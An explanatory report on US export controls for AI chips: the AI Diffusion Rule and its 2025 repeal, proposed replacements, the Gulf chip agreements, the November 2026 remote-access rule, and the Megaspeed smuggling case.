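Under strict enforcement, fast growth in chip output from Chinese factories would cut the American lead in 2030 from seventeen times to five times. These figures do not forecast Chinese exports, though, because they include American compute that Chinese firms rent and could not ship to Egypt or Malaysia.

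The rule's country caps covered 2025 through 2027, when China's shortage was likely to be severe, so the officials' reply was strongest for that period. Similar caps extended to 2030 would carry a greater risk of Chinese suppliers filling the gap, especially if Chinese output grew quickly.

### Chinese models on American chips

A shortage of Chinese chips does not limit the spread of Chinese models. Chinese open-weight models can run on Nvidia hardware, so a country can depend on both American chips and Chinese models.

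Harithas expected the AI Diffusion Rule to make Chinese open models more attractive. The exemption for open-weight models gave developers in tier-two countries a reason to publish their weights, but Harithas thought few would have enough chips to train such a model. Companies renting out compute might also refuse to help because they could not be sure the developer would publish the weights. He expected tier-two developers to build on efficient open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek instead. He wanted Washington to respond by supporting American open models and giving vetted foreign researchers access to computing power at US universities.

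Some American companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb faced no cap on American chips, yet its chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that the company uses Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Firms in India or Brazil might likewise choose Chinese models whether or not Washington limited their chips.

Chinese companies also sell the output of AI models running on servers in China, which People's Daily Online's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026) presents as a new kind of export. In the article's example, a designer in Southeast Asia can use a phone to have one of these models sharpen a product photo. Limits on American chip sales to the designer's country would not stop this, and the designer would not need a Chinese chip either.

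## Did his analysis affect the repeal, and what has happened since?

There is no public evidence that Winter-Levy's work affected the repeal. No official, lawmaker or news report appears to have credited it. The Trump administration had signaled that it would repeal the rule before he and Phillips-Robins published their article on May 8, 2025, and the Commerce Department announced its decision five days later. The article was mainly about what should replace the rule.

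### Four options for a replacement

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the administration could revise the country tiers, try to build an American monopoly, repeal the rule without replacing it, or bargain with each government separately. They preferred revised tiers, largely because they expected the other three to fail.

To pursue a monopoly, Washington would require licenses for chip exports to every country, including allies, and deny most applications. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this would slow American companies down, because the United States could not add electricity fast enough and the companies would need power from places like Australia, Canada and Norway. Allies could also retaliate. The effort to keep China from making its own advanced chips depends on Japan and the Netherlands, which restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. If they relaxed those restrictions,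 Chinese chipmakers could catch up quickly.

They saw two ways Washington could repeal the rule without replacing it. The milder was to return to the controls of late 2024, which covered arms-embargoed countries, the Gulf and Central Asia. They called this "far from the worst outcome," though they expected smuggling through Southeast Asia to continue. The more drastic was to drop all controls outside the arms-embargoed group, in which case Washington would lose its leverage over the Gulf states and much of the industry could move there.

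They objected to bilateral bargaining mostly because of the staff and time it would take. Four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) review license applications, and each can vote to refuse one or add conditions. Disputes can in theory go up to the president. They thought that with thousands of applications and no common policy, the government might block most exports without ever deciding to.

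Revised tiers would need capable officials too, but they would settle most cases in advance and leave fewer to argue over.

The article proposed five changes to the Biden version:

- Add Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Iceland and the rest of the European Union to the top tier.
- Tell other governments that they could earn a place in the top tier, a possibility the rule never mentioned.
- Cut the license-free allowance for each tier-two company from about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year to about 300, then double it annually for three years.
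- Give India a higher cap, since it would probably reach 50,000 quickly.
- Drop the 7 percent limit on how much of its compute a cloud company could place in one tier-two country, while keeping the 25 percent limit for the whole tier and requiring American companies to keep most of their compute at home.

Only the cut to the license-free allowance would have made the rule stricter. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy worried that a buyer could set up several shell companies, each with its own allowance. Ten shell companies could have bought 17,000 H100-equivalents a year under the rule, but only 3,000 in the first year under their proposal. Their proposed allowance would then have doubled each year, reducing the difference.

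| Year | Ten shell companies under the rule | Ten shell companies under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 17,000 | 3,000 |
| Second | 17,000 | 6,000 |
| Third | 17,000 | 12,000 |
| Fourth | 17,000 | 24,000 |

Over four years the total would have fallen from 68,000 to 45,000, though by the fourth year the new allowance would have been looser than the old one. The doubling was meant to keep pace with better chips, so 24,000 H100-equivalents would have mattered less by then. But the proposal would mainly have slowed this kind of buying for two or three years, and BIS would still have had to find the shell companies.

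### The announcement of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce them. It said the rule would have burdened companies, held back innovation, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier.

Winter-Levy had described both problems. But Nvidia and Oracle had also complained about the first, and governments such as Poland's about the second, so the overlap is weak evidence that officials were following him. The officials also chose a different remedy. He and Phillips-Robins would have moved Poland and Israel up a tier, while Commerce rejected the whole rule as "ill-conceived and counterproductive."

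Commerce promised a replacement "in the future," according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Besides warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, the department planned guidance on the consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models and on how companies could spot diversion. For the time being, the administration had chosen something close to the mild form of repeal without replacement.

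The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS sent a regulation rescinding parts of it for White House review on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

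### The Gulf agreements

The administration began bargaining in the Gulf the same week it dropped the rule. On May 15, 2025, while Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt data center campus that G42 would build. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centers at least as large as its own, align its security regulations more closely with those of the United States, and protect the chips against diversion.

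In November 2025 Commerce approved sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. By Harithas's conversion, that is about 133,000 H100-equivalents per company, more than two and a half times the rule's cap for an entire tier-two country. But G42 could have applied for approved status under the rule, which would have allowed it about 320,000 by 2027, so the November approvals were consistent with what the Biden administration had been prepared to accept. The preliminary UAE agreement was much larger. If all the chips were GB300s, G42's share alone would be about 380,000 H100-equivalents a year.

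Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned that Washington might give chips away for minor concessions. The UAE's promises were more than minor, and its commitments on security regulations and diversion directly addressed the risks of the export. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had wanted Washington to make the Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries, and the White House's public summary of the UAE deal listed no such commitment. This may be because G42 had already made such concessions under Biden, which left less to ask of the company, though not of the Emirati government. The governments did not publish the full agreement, so Washington may have won more than it announced.

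Their warning about delay fits events better. G42 waited six months after the announcement for approval of its own chips, even with the president's personal backing. That was one negotiation with a rich and eager buyer. They mainly feared dozens of such negotiations at once, which the administration has not attempted.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. This ended the worldwide license requirement and the country caps. BIS also removed the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide reach of US controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

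The rule replaces the old limits with two main controls. One covers Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centers that already served such customers had ninety days to get a license.

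Renting had been legal because BIS did not count providing computing power over the internet as an export. It gave this advice in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The threshold for a "large amount" is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds together data centers that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media are exempt. This exemption could be hard to police at a company like ByteDance, which needs computing power both for TikTok's recommendations and for training AI models.

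The other control requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these conditions require monthly filings. The older license requirements for the Gulf and Central Asia remain.

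The exemption for American companies resembles the fifth change in the May 2025 article, which would have given trusted cloud providers more freedom over where to build. The exemption goes further, because the new rule doesn't require these companies to keep any share of their compute in the United States. Poland and India can again buy chips without a cap, which addresses the complaint about second-tier status. But the new rule focuses almost entirely on China's access to chips and does little to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and allied countries, which was half the purpose of the tiers.

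The rule's drafting was unusual. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's official term for AI, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule came out within days of a scandal over the Singapore company Megaspeed.

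### Did smuggling move, or was it already there?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had forecast that new controls on Malaysia and Thailand, which officials seemed ready to impose in May 2025, would move smuggling elsewhere and force further rounds of controls. The administration did not add them in 2025, and until November 2026 exporters could send most chips to both countries without a license. Smugglers therefore had no new US license requirement there to escape before the November rule, which was another round of controls. The rule's inclusion of Brazil seems to match the pair's guess about Latin America, but if chips were leaking through Brazil, something other than new controls on Malaysia and Thailand had drawn the trade there. The forecast can be tested properly only from now on, as smugglers react to the five-country list. The rule lets the commerce secretary add more countries, which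 suggests that its drafters also expected smuggling to spread.

Megaspeed is a better test of what earlier controls did. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) writes, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, that Megaspeed changed owners three weeks after BIS extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered buyers worldwide in October 2023. Ownership passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, to a new company in Singapore. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba to be its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Sellers needed no license because the buyer was, on paper, Singaporean.

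Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), so diversion through Southeast Asia was already a concern well before the administration dropped the rule. The timing of the ownership change suggests that the 2023 controls shaped how Megaspeed was set up, though it does not prove that anyone moved an existing smuggling operation from another country. This evidence fits what Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote about the recent past, but it is weaker support for their forecast of where smuggling would go next.

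The case also shows how slowly enforcement can work. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. But McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Rhodium Group describes reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. The two departments instead said in their statement that the Justice Department took the lead after the June inspection.

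The case became a scandal in November 2026, when news broke of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of being a Chinese spy. China calls the accusation groundless. On November 23, Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, a trade blacklist (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

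Nobody has established publicly how many chips Megaspeed diverted, if any. Senators pressed Jensen Huang for numbers in December 2026, and McGuire found the answers evasive. Some of the Chinese use may have been legal, because Megaspeed could rent chips located in Southeast Asia to a Chinese customer until the new rule took effect.

If the government had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, Megaspeed would have needed a license or approved status for any large purchase from May 15, 2025. Orders worth billions of dollars include far more than 1,700 chips, so even a small group of shell companies could not have covered them. Officials could have asked who owned the company and who its customers were. The rule would not have affected chips Megaspeed had already bought.

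Megaspeed is one of several suspected cases. According to the Departments of Commerce and Justice, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged seventeen defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. That suggests large-scale diversion, but the number of charges also depends on how hard investigators look, so it cannot show whether smuggling grew after the repeal.

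### From limiting exports to promoting them

Winter-Levy's later work on exports has dealt more with supplying American AI than with limiting it. In July 2025, he and Lu published *The Other AI Race*, on promoting American AI in the Global South, whose countries made up much of the rule's second tier. The May article had already warned against seeming to shut those countries out for good.

That same month Trump ordered Commerce to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centers, models and applications, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. Winter-Levy discussed the program in March 2026. The program gives buyers a reason to choose American technology, which the AI Diffusion Rule did mainly through the size of its allowances.

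In June 2026 he backed a coalition of democracies to build data centers. Like the rule's top tier, the coalition would favor allies and leave out the Gulf monarchies. It would also help with the electricity shortage he had worried about since January 2025, because countries such as Canada and Norway have the large-scale power that American companies need.
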